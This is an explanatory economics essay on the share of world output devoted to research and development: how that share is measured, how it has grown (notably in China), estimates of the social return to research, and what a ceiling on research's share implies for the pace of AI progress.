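# The share of society's resources devoted to research and what it implies for the pace of AI progress

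## Why the share of resources given to research could limit progress

Research and development (R&D) takes up about 2% of the world's annual economic output, and the people who develop new artificial intelligence (AI) methods are a small fraction of 1% of humanity. Economists who study technical progress pay close attention to such shares. Finding new ideas takes people, money and equipment, so the share of its resources that a society devotes to research affects how fast its technology improves.

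The share of resources given to research could limit progress because it can't rise forever. Progress needs research effort, which is the size of the economy multiplied by the share spent on research. While that share rises, effort grows faster than the economy. But the share can't pass 100%, and in practice countries stop far below that. Once it levels off, effort can grow only about as fast as the economy, and progress should slow.

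AI is a pressing case because its inputs are growing much faster than the economy. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks), the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours estimates that the computing power available to train and run AI is tripling every year. It expects that growth to run into bottlenecks around 2030.

### The terms

Research intensity is spending on research and development (R&D) divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. It therefore depends on what statisticians count as R&D. Most of them follow the OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries. The OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material* defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new applications for it. Under the *Frascati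 Manual 2015*, the OECD's rulebook for these statistics, an activity must, among other things, be novel and uncertain in its outcome to count as R&D. Trying out a new way to train an AI model counts, while using a finished model to answer customers' questions does not.

Research effort means the total input to research in a year: people, equipment and computing power (compute). Compute is included because AI researchers can seldom judge an idea on paper. They have to train a model with the new method and measure how well it does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the compute used in such tests experimental compute and distinguishes it from training compute, which makes the model more capable. The paper also counts inference compute, which is used to run finished models, as research effort wherever those models help with research.

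The level of a technology is how good it is at a given date, and its rate of progress is the percentage by which that level rises in a year. If a country permanently moves more of its people into research, its technology may be permanently better but, some decades later, improve no faster than it did before the move. Economists call this a level effect.

### The growth identity

Write *R* for research effort, *s* for the share of the economy that goes to research and *Y* for the size of the economy. Then *R* = *s* × *Y*, and it follows that

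growth of research effort = growth of the share + growth of the economy.

This is true by definition, exactly for continuously compounded growth rates and very nearly for ordinary annual percentages. It is useful because the share has a fixed upper limit, while the economy has no known limit.

If a country raises research spending from 2% to 4% of GDP over 20 years, the share doubles, growing about 3.5% a year. If the economy grows 3% a year, research spending grows about 6.5% a year over that period. If the share then stops rising, growth in research spending falls back to 3% a year.

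| Year | Size of economy | Share to research | Research effort | Effort with the share held at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 4% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 4% | 6.5 | 3.3 |

In year 40, the country's research effort is still twice what it would have been otherwise, but the faster growth in that effort ended in year 20. To keep the extra 3.5% a year, the country would have to keep doubling the share of its output spent on research every 20 years, to 8% by year 40, 16% by year 60 and 64% by year 100. After about 113 years, it would be spending its entire output on research.

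Practical limits arrive much earlier. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *Despite the Odds, Global R&D Spending Grew Again in 2024* (Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues, 2025) ranks Israel highest for research intensity in 2024, at 6.33%, followed by South Korea at 5.32%. The country in the example would pass Israel after 33 years, though nobody has shown that 6.33% is a maximum.

In their world totals, both terms of the identity contributed to the growth in spending. Real R&D spending roughly tripled between 2000 and 2024, growing about 4.6% a year. Research intensity rose from 1.48% to about 2% over the same period, which accounts for about 1.25 percentage points of that annual growth. Growth in the world economy accounts for the rest. Between 2023 and 2024, intensity hardly changed and spending rose by about 3%, in step with output. This last comparison is weaker than it looks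 because, where a country had no recent figure, Bonaglia and colleagues applied its last known research intensity to the newer GDP, which assumes a flat share for that country.

The identity needs a correction when the prices of research inputs change. Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as the growth of spending minus the growth of input prices. If researchers' real pay rises 2% a year along with everyone else's, 3% more spending hires only 1% more researchers. The price of computing power, by contrast, falls quickly, so a constant share of GDP buys more of it each year. A ceiling on the share of GDP spent on research therefore limits the number of researchers more than the amount of compute.

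In lectures published in 1963, Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, argued that science's share of society's resources could not keep rising. By then, according to a review in The New York Review of Books, scientific workers were about 2% of the American labor force and R&D took about 2% of national product. Science had been doubling every 10 to 15 years for almost three centuries. Price reckoned that it had grown 100,000-fold and could not grow another hundredfold, since that would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*). A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, or 66 to 100 years at the historical pace. This fits his remark that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away. He expected growth to follow an S-curve, steep at first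 and then flat.

Price was right that the trend had to end, but he expected it to end too soon. Research's share of resources has a ceiling, so its growth must eventually stop, but the ceiling alone doesn't tell us when. As the Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* recounts, he thought saturation was already setting in by 1961, but science kept growing exponentially after that. Growth in the American share did slow. Bonaglia and colleagues put US research intensity at 3.45% in 2024, less than double the 1963 figure, and the share has grown by under 1% a year since Price wrote. Total research effort still kept rising because the economy grew and other countries, especially China, built up their own research.

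### Why effort has to keep growing

The argument also assumes that a fixed number of researchers cannot keep improving technology by a fixed percentage every year forever. Economists have disputed this assumption, and in many growth models a fixed number of researchers can do so. If that is right, a research share that had levelled off would not slow progress, and a higher share would make progress permanently faster.

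The economist Charles Jones has argued since the 1990s that more research does not bring permanently faster growth, largely on the basis of one comparison. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) points out that the share of American workers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993, to a little over three-quarters of 1%, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate as before, close to 1.8% a year over 125 years. If more research brought permanently faster growth, that rate should have risen.

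His explanation is that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so research effort has to grow just to keep progress steady. On this account, the rising share was holding American growth above the rate it could sustain. Growth looked stable and would have continued to look stable until the share stopped rising, and then fallen gradually toward its long-run rate.

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, made a rough estimate of how much American growth came from a rising research share. Income per person has grown about 2% a year since the 1950s, and he credits half of that to new ideas. He assumes that each 1% of growth in research effort eventually yields a third of a percent of growth in income, and that the labor force grew 1% a year. These assumptions imply that the research share of the workforce grew about 2% a year, a figure he did not check by counting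 researchers. The rising share then supplied roughly 0.7 percentage points of annual income growth and the growing population 0.3, and only the population's contribution can last.

An earlier estimate, from Fernald and Jones (2014), is larger. In *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, they attributed 1.2 percentage points a year, or 58% of the growth in American output per hour between 1950 and 2007, to the rising share of workers in research across the advanced countries. They did not account for the better use of talent as discrimination declined, to which Jones later attributed 0.3 points. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in both estimates the rising share contributed more to growth than the rising population did.

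Under the same assumption of one third, a country that permanently doubles its research share eventually has an income about 26% higher than it would otherwise have been (two to the power of one third), while its growth rate returns to where it was. In Jones's calculations, growth takes between 4 and about 200 years to fall halfway back, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If they get harder to find only slowly in a field, its growth can stay elevated long after research effort increases.

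### Two readings of a small share

People draw opposite conclusions from a research share of 2%. Some take it to mean that the world is making little effort now, and that the progress we see comes from a small fraction of what societies could put into it. Others, including Jones, take it to mean that effort could rise many times over. He counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers in a world of more than 7 billion people, or one or two in every thousand, and sees "ample scope" to add more over the next century even if the population shrinks.

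Both conclusions are correct, because one is about how much effort goes into research today and the other is about how much that effort could grow. Headroom here means the factor by which an input can still grow before it reaches a stated ceiling. If research receives 2% of output, its headroom is 50 when the ceiling is all of output, and a little over 3 when the ceiling is Israel's share. Most of the disagreement over how far research could expand is about where the ceiling lies.

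If the share of resources given to research can grow fiftyfold before reaching its limit, it will reach that limit in 113 years if it grows 3.5% a year, but in less than four years if it triples annually. A small starting share is therefore much less reassuring for an input that grows as fast as AI's computing power than for science in general.

There is decent evidence that many more people could become researchers. Fernald and Jones note that China and India, which hold more than a third of the world's population, had probably contributed very little to the technological frontier in the half-century before they wrote. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, according to research that Jones cites. In the OECD countries, growth in the number of researchers slowed from 4.1% a year in 1981–2003 to 2.8% in 2003–2018. Most of the slowdown disappears when China and Russia are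 included, though Jones is unsure how much Chinese research was catching up with existing technology.

Even a large expansion of research would raise growth only moderately across the economy as a whole. Jones calculates that three to seven times as many researchers would raise incomes by 44% to 91% in the long run. If half of that gain came within a century, annual growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher. He also suspects that official figures undercount research, since they mostly leave out starting new firms. If so, research already takes a larger share of resources than the figures show, which leaves less room to increase it.

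### Money, people and computing power

Research spending as a share of GDP is limited by how much consumption and other investment a society will give up. The supply of able researchers is another limit, because a government can double a research budget faster than it can double their number. Price thought this limit was severe. He estimated that the number of good scientists rises only as the square root of the number of all scientists, while the cost of research rises as the square of the number of all scientists. Tripling the number of good scientists would then take nine times as many scientists and 81 times the money. If research spending started at 2% of GDP, it would then exceed the whole of GDP. The exponents should be treated with some caution. In their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield quote a colleague's remark that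 Price took data seriously, but not too seriously. Still, a society could run short of talented researchers well before it runs short of people to employ in research.

The computing power available for AI depends on AI's share of the world's chip output, and that share may have little room left to grow. According to 80,000 Hours, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all of the leading AI chips, and until recently its most advanced production lines mostly made chips for mobile phones. Production of AI chips could grow much faster than chip production overall because it was taking over that capacity. AI chips now use about half of it, so taking over the rest would only about double their supply. After that, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories and gets more computing out of each chip.

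The chip case also shows why the world's 2% research intensity is a poor guide to AI research alone. AI research is a share of all research, which is itself a share of the economy, so the identity needs another term for AI's share of research. AI research effort can grow because AI takes a larger share of research, research takes a larger share of output, or output grows. AI can expand for years while the world's research intensity stays flat, by drawing people and chips away from other work.

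Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by averaging their growth rates, weighting each by its share of total research spending. If a laboratory spends half its budget on researchers, whose number grows 20% a year, and half on compute, which grows 100% a year, its research effort grows about 60% a year. The average works if one input can substitute for another. If researchers can do nothing without chips, or chips are useless without researchers, the scarcer input limits the pace, and the relevant headroom is the smallest of the three. Cunningham and colleagues name both human labor and experimental compute as possible bottlenecks. How long labor remains one depends on how much of the researchers' work AI systems can take over.

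## How much of gross product goes into research

The world spends about 2% of gross product on research, a figure that combines national estimates. Most governments make their estimates by asking companies, universities and public institutes what they spent on research in a year. The results depend on what respondents count as research and how statisticians estimate late or missing figures.

### What counts as research

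The OECD's *Frascati Manual*, first issued in 1963, gives five tests for research. The work must be novel, creative, systematic and uncertain in its outcome, and other people must be able to use or reproduce its results. Statisticians sort this work into three types, which *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (国家统计局, 2026), the Chinese statistics office's yearly report on research spending, defines in much the same way. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work to learn the principles behind what we observe, with no particular use in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical purpose. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create new products and processes or improve old ones.

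A mathematician who studies why large AI models learn so well from examples is doing basic research. A team that looks for a training method to make models better at mathematics is doing applied research, and engineers who build a new model with that method are doing experimental development.

Research spending covers wages, materials, and the buildings and equipment that organizations buy for research. It excludes the cost of producing and selling the result. For example, it includes a drug company's clinical trials but not the factory that makes its drugs.

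Most R&D spending goes to development. China spent 2.80% of its GDP on R&D in 2025, of which 81.5% went to development, 11.3% to applied research and 7.2% to basic research, so basic research came to 0.20% of GDP. China spends 3.5 times as much as Japan on R&D but only about 2.3 times as much on basic research, according to 刘 (2026), *2025年全国共投入研究与试验发展经费突破3.9万亿 保持稳定增长趋势*. These ratios imply that basic research gets a larger share in Japan, about 11%. The share in the United States is about 15%, according to the National Science Foundation.

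If the world's share lies between those of China and the United States, basic research, such as the search for new laws of nature, takes between 0.14% and 0.3% of gross world product. That is roughly a tenth of the 2% that goes to research overall.

### How statisticians collect the figures

China publishes its method along with its results. Its statistics office surveys all industrial and service companies above a certain size, all government research institutes and all universities. It surveys a sample of the smaller companies and scales up their answers. For most other organizations, it estimates the figures from related data.

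Survey returns on research spending vary in quality. Chinese universities submit three quick figures in January and full returns in March. A review for the officials who collect them, *2025年科技统计工作总结与回顾* (2025), describes large gaps between the two in some provinces. In one case, research spending grew 1.8% according to the quick figures and 17.6% according to the full returns. The reviewers blamed careless form-filling and confusion over how to calculate the figures. They asked 16 provincial offices to check again, and four corrected their data. Such errors should not move the national figure much, because universities account for only 8.7% of China's research spending. Even if 15% of the reported university spending did not exist, China's total research spending would fall only from 2.80% to 2.76% of GDP.

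Figures that arrive late matter more, at least for estimates of recent growth. The data behind NCSES's *Gross domestic expenditures on R&D and R&D intensity* (2026), a comparison by US government statisticians, had no 2024 figure for the United Kingdom. Bonaglia and colleagues fill such gaps with a country's last known research intensity, and may have done so for China. They put China at 2.65% in 2024, the figure China first published for 2023. The official figure for 2024 is now 2.69%.

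That small difference could have a large effect on the growth rate. Chinese research spending rose 8.9% in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025), while the Chinese economy grew about 5%. China does more than a quarter of the world's research. If the world total is based on Chinese research growing only as fast as the Chinese economy, it understates world research growth in 2024 by about one percentage point, and the true figure would be about 4% rather than 3%.

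Forecasts have been off by about as much. In September 2025, WIPO expected world research spending to grow 2.3% that year, according to *Η Κίνα για πρώτη φορά στην πρώτη δεκάδα των πιο καινοτόμων χωρών* (ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, 2025). A year later, WIPO estimated that it had grown more than 3.3%. The rise in research intensity since 2000 has added only about 1.25 percentage points to annual growth in research spending, so one or two years of data are too few to tell whether that rise has stopped.

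### The latest figures

The table gives Bonaglia and colleagues' 2024 estimates. Spending is in 2015 dollars, converted at purchasing-power parity, the exchange rates that make the same goods cost the same in every country.

| Economy | Research intensity | Spending (billions) | Part of world spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5.32% | about $126 | 4% |
| United States | 3.45% | $782 | 27% |
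| Japan | 3.45% | $186 | 6% |
| Germany | 3.11% | $132 | 5% |
| China | 2.65% | $786 | 27% |
| Türkiye | 1.42% | $43 | 1.5% |
| Brazil | 1.15% | $38 | 1.3% |
| Indonesia | 0.28% | $11 | 0.4% |
| World | about 2% | $2,870 | 100% |

Israel spends a larger share than any of them, at 6.33%. Few countries are close to the world average. About 72% of economies spend less than 1% of GDP on research, and 53% spend less than 0.5%. The United States and China together do more than half of the world's research, so the world average depends mainly on a few countries.

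In 2025, China's research intensity passed the OECD average of 2.72% for the first time. It now ranks 12th in the world, according to the Global Times' *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025*. About half of that 8.2% growth in spending came from research intensity, which rose about 4%, from 2.69% to 2.80%. The rest came from GDP in current prices, which also grew about 4%. In the world as a whole since 2000, rising research intensity has supplied little more than a quarter of the growth in research spending.

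The OECD estimates that research spending in its member countries grew 2.6% in real terms in 2024, the same as in 2023. Spending rose 3.4% in the United States and more than 5% in Japan and South Korea, but only 0.4% in the European Union, and it fell in Germany. Companies now do 73% of the research in OECD countries, up from 67% in 2010, and 77% of it in China. Governments can encourage company research with contracts and tax relief, but they directly control only a minor part of total spending. Any rise in research intensity therefore depends mostly on companies, which spend on research when they expect it to be profitable.

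WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) describes most of the growth in innovation investment in 2025 as below trend. WIPO expects world research spending to rise 3.6% in 2026, to $3.4 trillion, according to ETV Bharat's *India Ranks 38th In Global Innovation Index 2026, Tops South Asia* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *AI driving up innovation investment, says UN* that this would be faster than the world economy is growing. If the economy grows 3%, research's share of gross product would rise only slightly, from 2.00% to about 2.01%.

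Comparing the $3.4 trillion with the $2.87 trillion for 2024 doesn't give a valid growth rate. Growth of 3.3% and then 3.6% would raise the older figure to only $3.07 trillion, so WIPO must have changed its price base or revised its earlier estimates. Dividing the new total by an older estimate of world output would make research intensity appear to have jumped.

### Where the growth since 2000 came from

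China accounts for a large part of the growth in world research spending since 2000. Bonaglia and colleagues report that Chinese spending rose almost twentyfold, from $41 billion to $786 billion, while American spending roughly doubled, from $359 billion to $782 billion. The American share of the world total in each year implies that the world spent about $970 billion in 2000, and that China supplied about 39% of the increase since then and the United States about 22%.

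Taking China out of the total shows what happened elsewhere. This calculation also requires China's research intensity in 2000, which was about 0.9% according to official statistics. The parts in the table don't add up exactly because of compounding and rounding.

| 2000–2024, growth per year | Research spending | From the rising share | From economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 4.6% | 1.25 points | 3.3 points |
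| China | 13% | 4.6 points | 8.2 points |
| World without China | 3.4% | 0.8 points | 2.6 points |

Research intensity also rose outside China, from about 1.5% to 1.8%, but global research intensity would have risen much more slowly without China. China's research intensity roughly tripled in 24 years, and it can't do so again, because that would take it to about 8%, well above Israel's.

The rise also sped up. World research intensity was about 1.6% in 2010, so it grew about 0.8% a year in the first decade and 1.6% a year after that. The published 2010 figure has only one decimal place, so these rates are rough, but rounding alone could not reverse their order.

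### How many people do research

UNESCO's *Science Report* of 2021 reports that the world had about 8.9 million researchers in 2018, or roughly 1,160 per million people. The number is in full-time equivalents, so two professors who each spend half their time on research count as one researcher.

Counts of research workers include technicians, laboratory assistants and administrators, so they are considerably higher than counts of researchers alone, and confusing the two leads to large errors. China reports spending 487,000 yuan per full-time research worker in 2025. Dividing its total research spending by that amount gives about 8.1 million workers, nearly as many as UNESCO's count of researchers worldwide. The Chinese number includes support staff and is seven years newer, so it does not mean that China has most of the world's researchers.

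The same division for 2024 gives about 7.6 million workers, so China's research workforce grew by between 6% and 7% in a year. Spending per worker rose only 1.5%, which means most of the increase in total spending reflected the larger workforce.

Researchers are about 0.12% of the world's population, while research takes about 2% of world output. Spending per researcher is more than 15 times the average output per person. This is partly because most researchers live in rich countries and earn more than the average there, and partly because the money also pays for support staff, equipment and buildings. To double its research, a country needs to add a far smaller share of its population than of its output, but the people it adds need long training.

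### The first estimates

J. D. Bernal, a British physicist, made one of the first international comparisons in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He estimated that research took about 0.1% of national income in Britain, 0.6% in the United States and 0.8% in the Soviet Union, and he argued that Britain should spend between 0.5% and 1%. The eightfold gap between Britain and the Soviet Union is doubtful because Bernal had no common definition of research for the three countries and was a Marxist who admired Soviet planning of science. His figures are better evidence that all three countries spent a far smaller share of income on research than rich countries do now.

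The American figures become reliable in 1953, when the National Science Foundation's yearly series begins. Research took about 1.3% of American GDP that year and about 2.8% in 1964, at the height of the space race. The 1964 share is higher than the rough 2% that Price's reviewer gave for that period. As the government cut its spending on space and defense research, the share fell to about 2.1% by the late 1970s, and it didn't clearly pass its 1964 peak until the late 2010s.

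The American share grew almost 7% a year for 11 years, and has grown about 0.35% a year on average in the six decades since. The rapid growth ended in 1964 because the government changed its priorities, and several countries now exceed the level the share had reached by then. A research share can level off for decades while still far from any physical limit.

### How far to trust the measure

Companies sometimes have a reason to call other spending research. China, for example, cut the profit tax from 25% to 15% for companies in certain high-technology fields if their research spending passed a set percentage of sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used tax records from this scheme to estimate that relabelling accounted for about 24% of reported research spending. If that were true of every Chinese company, China's research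 intensity in 2025 would be about 2.3%, not 2.8%. That correction is surely too large, since most companies are not close to a threshold where relabelling brings such a reward. Relabelling also distorts the level of research spending more than its growth rate, which is still measured correctly if companies mislabel the same fraction every year.

Comparing countries' total research spending raises a different problem, because it requires converting currencies. Research intensity doesn't, because a country's research spending and GDP are in the same currency. At purchasing-power parity, China spends about as much as the United States, 4.2 times as much as Japan and 5.9 times as much as Germany. Chinese statisticians' figures, reported by 刘, apparently use market exchange rates. They put China second to the United States, at 3.5 times Japan and 3.4 times Germany, so Germany spends slightly more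 than Japan instead of less.

The world's research intensity, the share of its output spent on research, depends on whether countries' outputs are compared at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power parity. Suppose a rich country produces 100 units of output and spends 3% of it on research, while a poorer country spends 1%. If the poorer country's output is 50 at market exchange rates, the two together spend 2.3% on research. If its output is 100 at purchasing-power parity, they spend 2.0%. Purchasing-power parity lowers the world figure because it gives more weight to poorer countries, which tend to have low research intensity.

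Neither purchasing-power parity nor market exchange rates are right for all kinds of research. Purchasing-power parity uses the prices of ordinary goods and services. It works fairly well for wages, since a researcher in China costs much less than one in California, but badly for equipment sold on a world market. A laboratory in a poor country pays about as many dollars for an advanced chip as one in a rich country, so market exchange rates are the better guide to how much computing power a research budget can buy.

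Official figures also miss a good deal of invention. China's survey covers companies and institutions, so it leaves out people who invent things at home or write free software in their spare time. Jones suspects that the work of starting new firms is a larger omission. Nobody has a good estimate of how much all this work would add. If it has grown in line with measured research, leaving it out makes the share too low but doesn't affect its trend.

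Research spending is harder to identify in AI than in most fields, because AI companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers. Corporate research spending rose 5.8% in 2025, to $1.5 trillion, mainly because of software, AI and defense, according to WIPO figures reported in Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026). Sacha Wunsch-Vincent, who co-edits WIPO's index, said that traditional big spenders such as drug and car companies were cutting back, The Straits Times reported.

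The corporate figure must cover only part of companies' research, because it is less than half of the world total, while official surveys attribute 73% of research in the OECD countries to companies. It is therefore more useful for seeing which industries are growing than for estimating companies' total research spending.

Whether a training run counts as research depends on the five tests. A run that tries a new method passes them, but retraining the same model on newer data with a method the company knows will work is closer to routine production. Many large runs both test new methods and produce the model the company will sell, so two companies could honestly report the same run differently.

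Measured research spending also depends on when the cost of a data center is counted. Suppose a company buys a $10 billion data center and uses half of it for research. Under the Frascati rules, the research half counts in full in the year of purchase, which adds $5 billion to research spending that year. In its own accounts, the company spreads the cost over the life of the equipment, so with a five-year life it records $1 billion a year for the research half. If the company rents the computing power instead, its fees count as research spending when it pays them, and the data center counts as ordinary investment by its owner.

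These choices can noticeably change the world figure. World output is about $143 trillion in the prices that Bonaglia and colleagues use, so counting $100 billion of data centers as research would raise world research intensity by about 0.07 percentage points, which is about three years' rise at the average pace since 2000.

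## How much of the surplus goes into research, and how high it could go

A country can't put its whole gross product into research, because people live on most of it and some of it replaces worn-out machines and buildings. The rest is the surplus, which is a better guide than gross product to how far research could expand. But economists define the surplus in several ways, and American research spending ranges from about 5% of it to 28 times its size, depending on the definition.

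### Three definitions of the surplus

Paul Baran, a Marxist economist at Stanford, made the surplus central to his book *The Political Economy of Growth* (1957). He defined the potential surplus as what an economy could produce with all its usable resources, minus essential consumption. It includes the resources that go into luxuries, as well as output lost to unemployment and idle factories. National accounts don't include it, because calculating it requires deciding which consumption is essential.

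National saving is the income that households, companies and governments have left after consumption. Baran called this the actual surplus. Net saving is gross saving minus the money a country needs to replace worn-out capital. Because national accounts now treat research as investment, gross saving includes the money spent on research.

Operating profit is what companies have left from sales after wages, materials and other running costs. American companies deduct research spending before they report a profit. A company that earns $100 million before research and spends $40 million on research reports a profit of $60 million. Its research spending is 40% of profit before research, or 67% of reported profit. National accountants instead deduct only the value that past research lost during the year, so their profit figures are easier to compare with research spending.

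The potential surplus in the United States in 2024 was roughly 66% of GDP, ignoring unemployed resources. This estimate subtracts essential consumption, which comes to between 17% and 18% of GDP at $15,000 per person, close to the official poverty line for someone living alone. It also subtracts the replacement of worn-out capital, which takes about another 17%, the gap between gross and net saving.

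The table compares each definition of the surplus with American research spending, which was 3.45% of GDP in 2024, or about $1 trillion. The figures for gross and net saving come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross saving as a percentage of gross national income* (2026) and *Net saving* (2026). The profit row assumes pre-tax corporate profits of about $4 trillion.

| Surplus in the United States, 2024 | Part of GDP | Research as a share of it |
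|---|---|---|
| Potential surplus, essential consumption of $15,000 per person | 66% | 5% |
| Potential surplus, essential consumption of $30,000 per person | 48% | 7% |
| Gross national saving | 16.7% | 21% |
| Corporate profits before tax | 14% | 25% |
| Net national saving | 0.1% | 2,800% |

The profit row includes all research, whoever pays for it. Companies fund about 73% of American research, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2023), so company-funded research is closer to 18% of profits.

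Net national saving is a poor measure of what the United States can spend on research. It was only $36 billion in 2024 and $139 billion in 2025, because government deficits absorbed nearly everything that households and companies saved. Private net saving was at an annual rate of about $2.1 trillion in late 2024 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Net private saving*, 2026), about twice research spending. The United States also borrows from abroad, which lets it invest more than it saves.

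Gross saving and the potential surplus are more useful measures, since each sets a limit on research under different conditions. Without cutting consumption, the United States could expand research almost fivefold before it used up gross saving, but it would then build no houses, roads or power stations. Using the whole potential surplus, it could expand research 19-fold if Americans were willing to live on $15,000 each.

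The estimates for the world are rougher. Essential consumption of $10 a day for each of about 8 billion people is roughly a fifth of gross world product. If capital wears out at the American rate, research takes about 3% of what remains after essential consumption and depreciation. Gross saving is a little over a quarter of world output, so research takes about 8% of that saving.

### Why companies don't spend more

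Companies do most research for profit, but much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a research project would yield benefits worth 20% of its cost every year, but competitors copy the result and customers pay less for it than it is worth to them. If the company would earn only 5% a year from the project and could earn 7% elsewhere, it will turn the project down.

The largest benefits may come decades later and in other industries. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, give the example of research on bacteria from the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park, which led to the gene-copying methods that the biotechnology industry depends on. (This Jones is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not the growth economist Charles Jones.)

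Companies can also have reasons to do too much research. A firm that makes a machine slightly more cheaply than its rivals may take over their whole market and earn far more than the improvement is worth to society. Several firms may also race to invent the same thing. Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger, so they have tried to measure the return to society directly.

Most of these measurements find that society gains more than the company does. In the evidence Jones and Summers review, the private return is 20% to 30% a year. Estimates of the extra benefit to other firms are usually positive but vary widely. A private return of 20% is well above what shareholders normally earn, so copying by competitors can't be the only reason companies don't invest more in research. Risk is probably another. Jones and Summers describe a leading venture capital firm whose partners'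 first scores for new companies barely predicted how those investments turned out.

### How much research would be worth paying for

*Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Charles Jones and Williams, 1998) estimates that the best level of spending on applied research by companies is at least two to four times the actual level. The estimate does not cover basic science.

The working-paper version, by Jones and Williams (1997), shows how to calculate the social return to research. Suppose society moves one dollar from consumption to research this year, then cuts research next year by just enough to bring the stock of ideas back to where it would have been anyway. The social return is the extra consumption society gets next year, compared with the dollar it gave up.

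Earlier economists had estimated returns by checking whether industries that did more research became more productive. Jones and Williams showed that, in their model, this approach captures the extra output from new ideas but slightly understates the full return. The return it measures is

measured return = λ × productivity growth ÷ research's share of output,

where λ (lambda), the duplication penalty, is below one if researchers who work at the same time partly repeat each other's work. The return falls as the share rises, because in their model a higher share doesn't raise the long-run growth rate. If an economy quadruples the share, each dollar eventually earns a quarter as much.

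Spending is at its best level when the social return has fallen to the return on other investments, *r*. This gives

best share ÷ actual share = measured return ÷ [*r* − (1 − λ) × growth of output].

Jones and Williams used a measured return of 28% to 30%, near the low end of published estimates, and set *r* at 7%, the average real return on American stocks over a century. Without duplication, λ is one and the last term disappears, so the best share is about 4.3 times the actual one (30 ÷ 7).

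Oddly, duplication raises the best share. If λ is 0.5 and output grows 3% a year, the denominator falls to 5.5% and the best share is about 5.5 times the actual one. The measured return already reflects the wasted work, so the formula does not subtract it again. As research grows, researchers also duplicate more of each other's work and new ideas become more expensive, which makes it slightly better to do research now than later.

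The best share to spend on research depends heavily on the return to research. Industry studies that Jones and Williams list found returns of 17% to 34% within the industry that did the research. At 17%, the best share is about 2.4 times the actual share. Including benefits to industries that buy the improved products raises the average return to nearly 100%, and the best share to about 14 times the actual share. These multiples assume that investors require a 7% return. If they require 14%, a 28% return on research justifies only doubling the actual share.

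American companies now fund research worth about 2.5% of GDP. If they funded two to four times as much, and governments and others kept spending what they do now, total research would reach between 6% and 11% of GDP. Israel spends about 6%. Spending 11% would take the equivalent of two-thirds of America's present gross saving, so Americans would have to consume less, borrow more abroad or give up much other investment. These figures assume that returns estimated decades ago still hold.

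### What a dollar of research returns

Jones and Summers avoid measuring each industry's return by starting from the growth of the whole economy. Imagine that the United States skips one year of research and then continues with exactly the projects it had planned. It saves one year's research budget but reaches every later level of productivity a year late. If all growth in income per person comes from research, the benefit per dollar is

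benefit ÷ cost = (*g* ÷ *r*) ÷ (research's share of GDP),

where *g* is that growth rate and *r* is now the rate at which society discounts future income. With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and a research share of 2.7%, each dollar returns $13.30. Failed projects don't need a separate correction, because the share includes their cost.

The main weakness is that research gets the credit for all growth. In the estimate described earlier, Charles Jones attributed only half of American growth to new ideas. That would cut the return to about $6.70. Jones and Summers make several corrections of their own, each applied to the original $13.30:

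| Assumption | Return per dollar |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | $13.30 |
| Benefits begin after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits begin after 20 years | $4.90 |
| New ideas are useful only with new equipment, whose cost also counts | $4.00 |
| Official statistics overstate inflation by 0.65 points a year | $18.10 |

They regard about $5 as a conservative estimate. Counting better health would raise it, since GDP largely misses the value of longer lives. In *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, Clancy includes health and estimates an average of about $11. He also finds suggestive evidence that the return has declined since the early 2000s, though he thinks AI may reverse this.

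An average return doesn't tell a government what the next dollar would bring. For that, Jones and Summers multiply the average by

λ ÷ [1 + (λ − θ) × *g* ÷ *r*],

where θ (theta) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. It is above zero if earlier discoveries help and below zero if researchers have already found the easy ideas. Because λ and θ together must produce the growth that America has actually had, choosing one determines the other. If θ is zero, λ is 0.9 and the next dollar returns $9.00. If θ is 0.75, λ is 0.23 and it returns $3.70, even though doubling the number of researchers would then produce only 17% more innovation at that moment.

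These estimates of the next dollar's return are probably too high. Jones and Summers assume that research effort grew 2% a year, which they describe as the growth rate of the labor force, but the share of workers in research was also rising. If effort grew 4% a year and θ is zero, λ falls to 0.45 and the next dollar returns about $5. That is still a good return, but much closer to their cautious estimates than to $13.30.

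### Talent, wages and wasted effort

These calculations estimate how much more research would be worth paying for, but not how quickly a country could expand it. Most research money goes to salaries. If a government suddenly spends more, laboratories compete for the people who already have the skills, and part of the money raises their pay.

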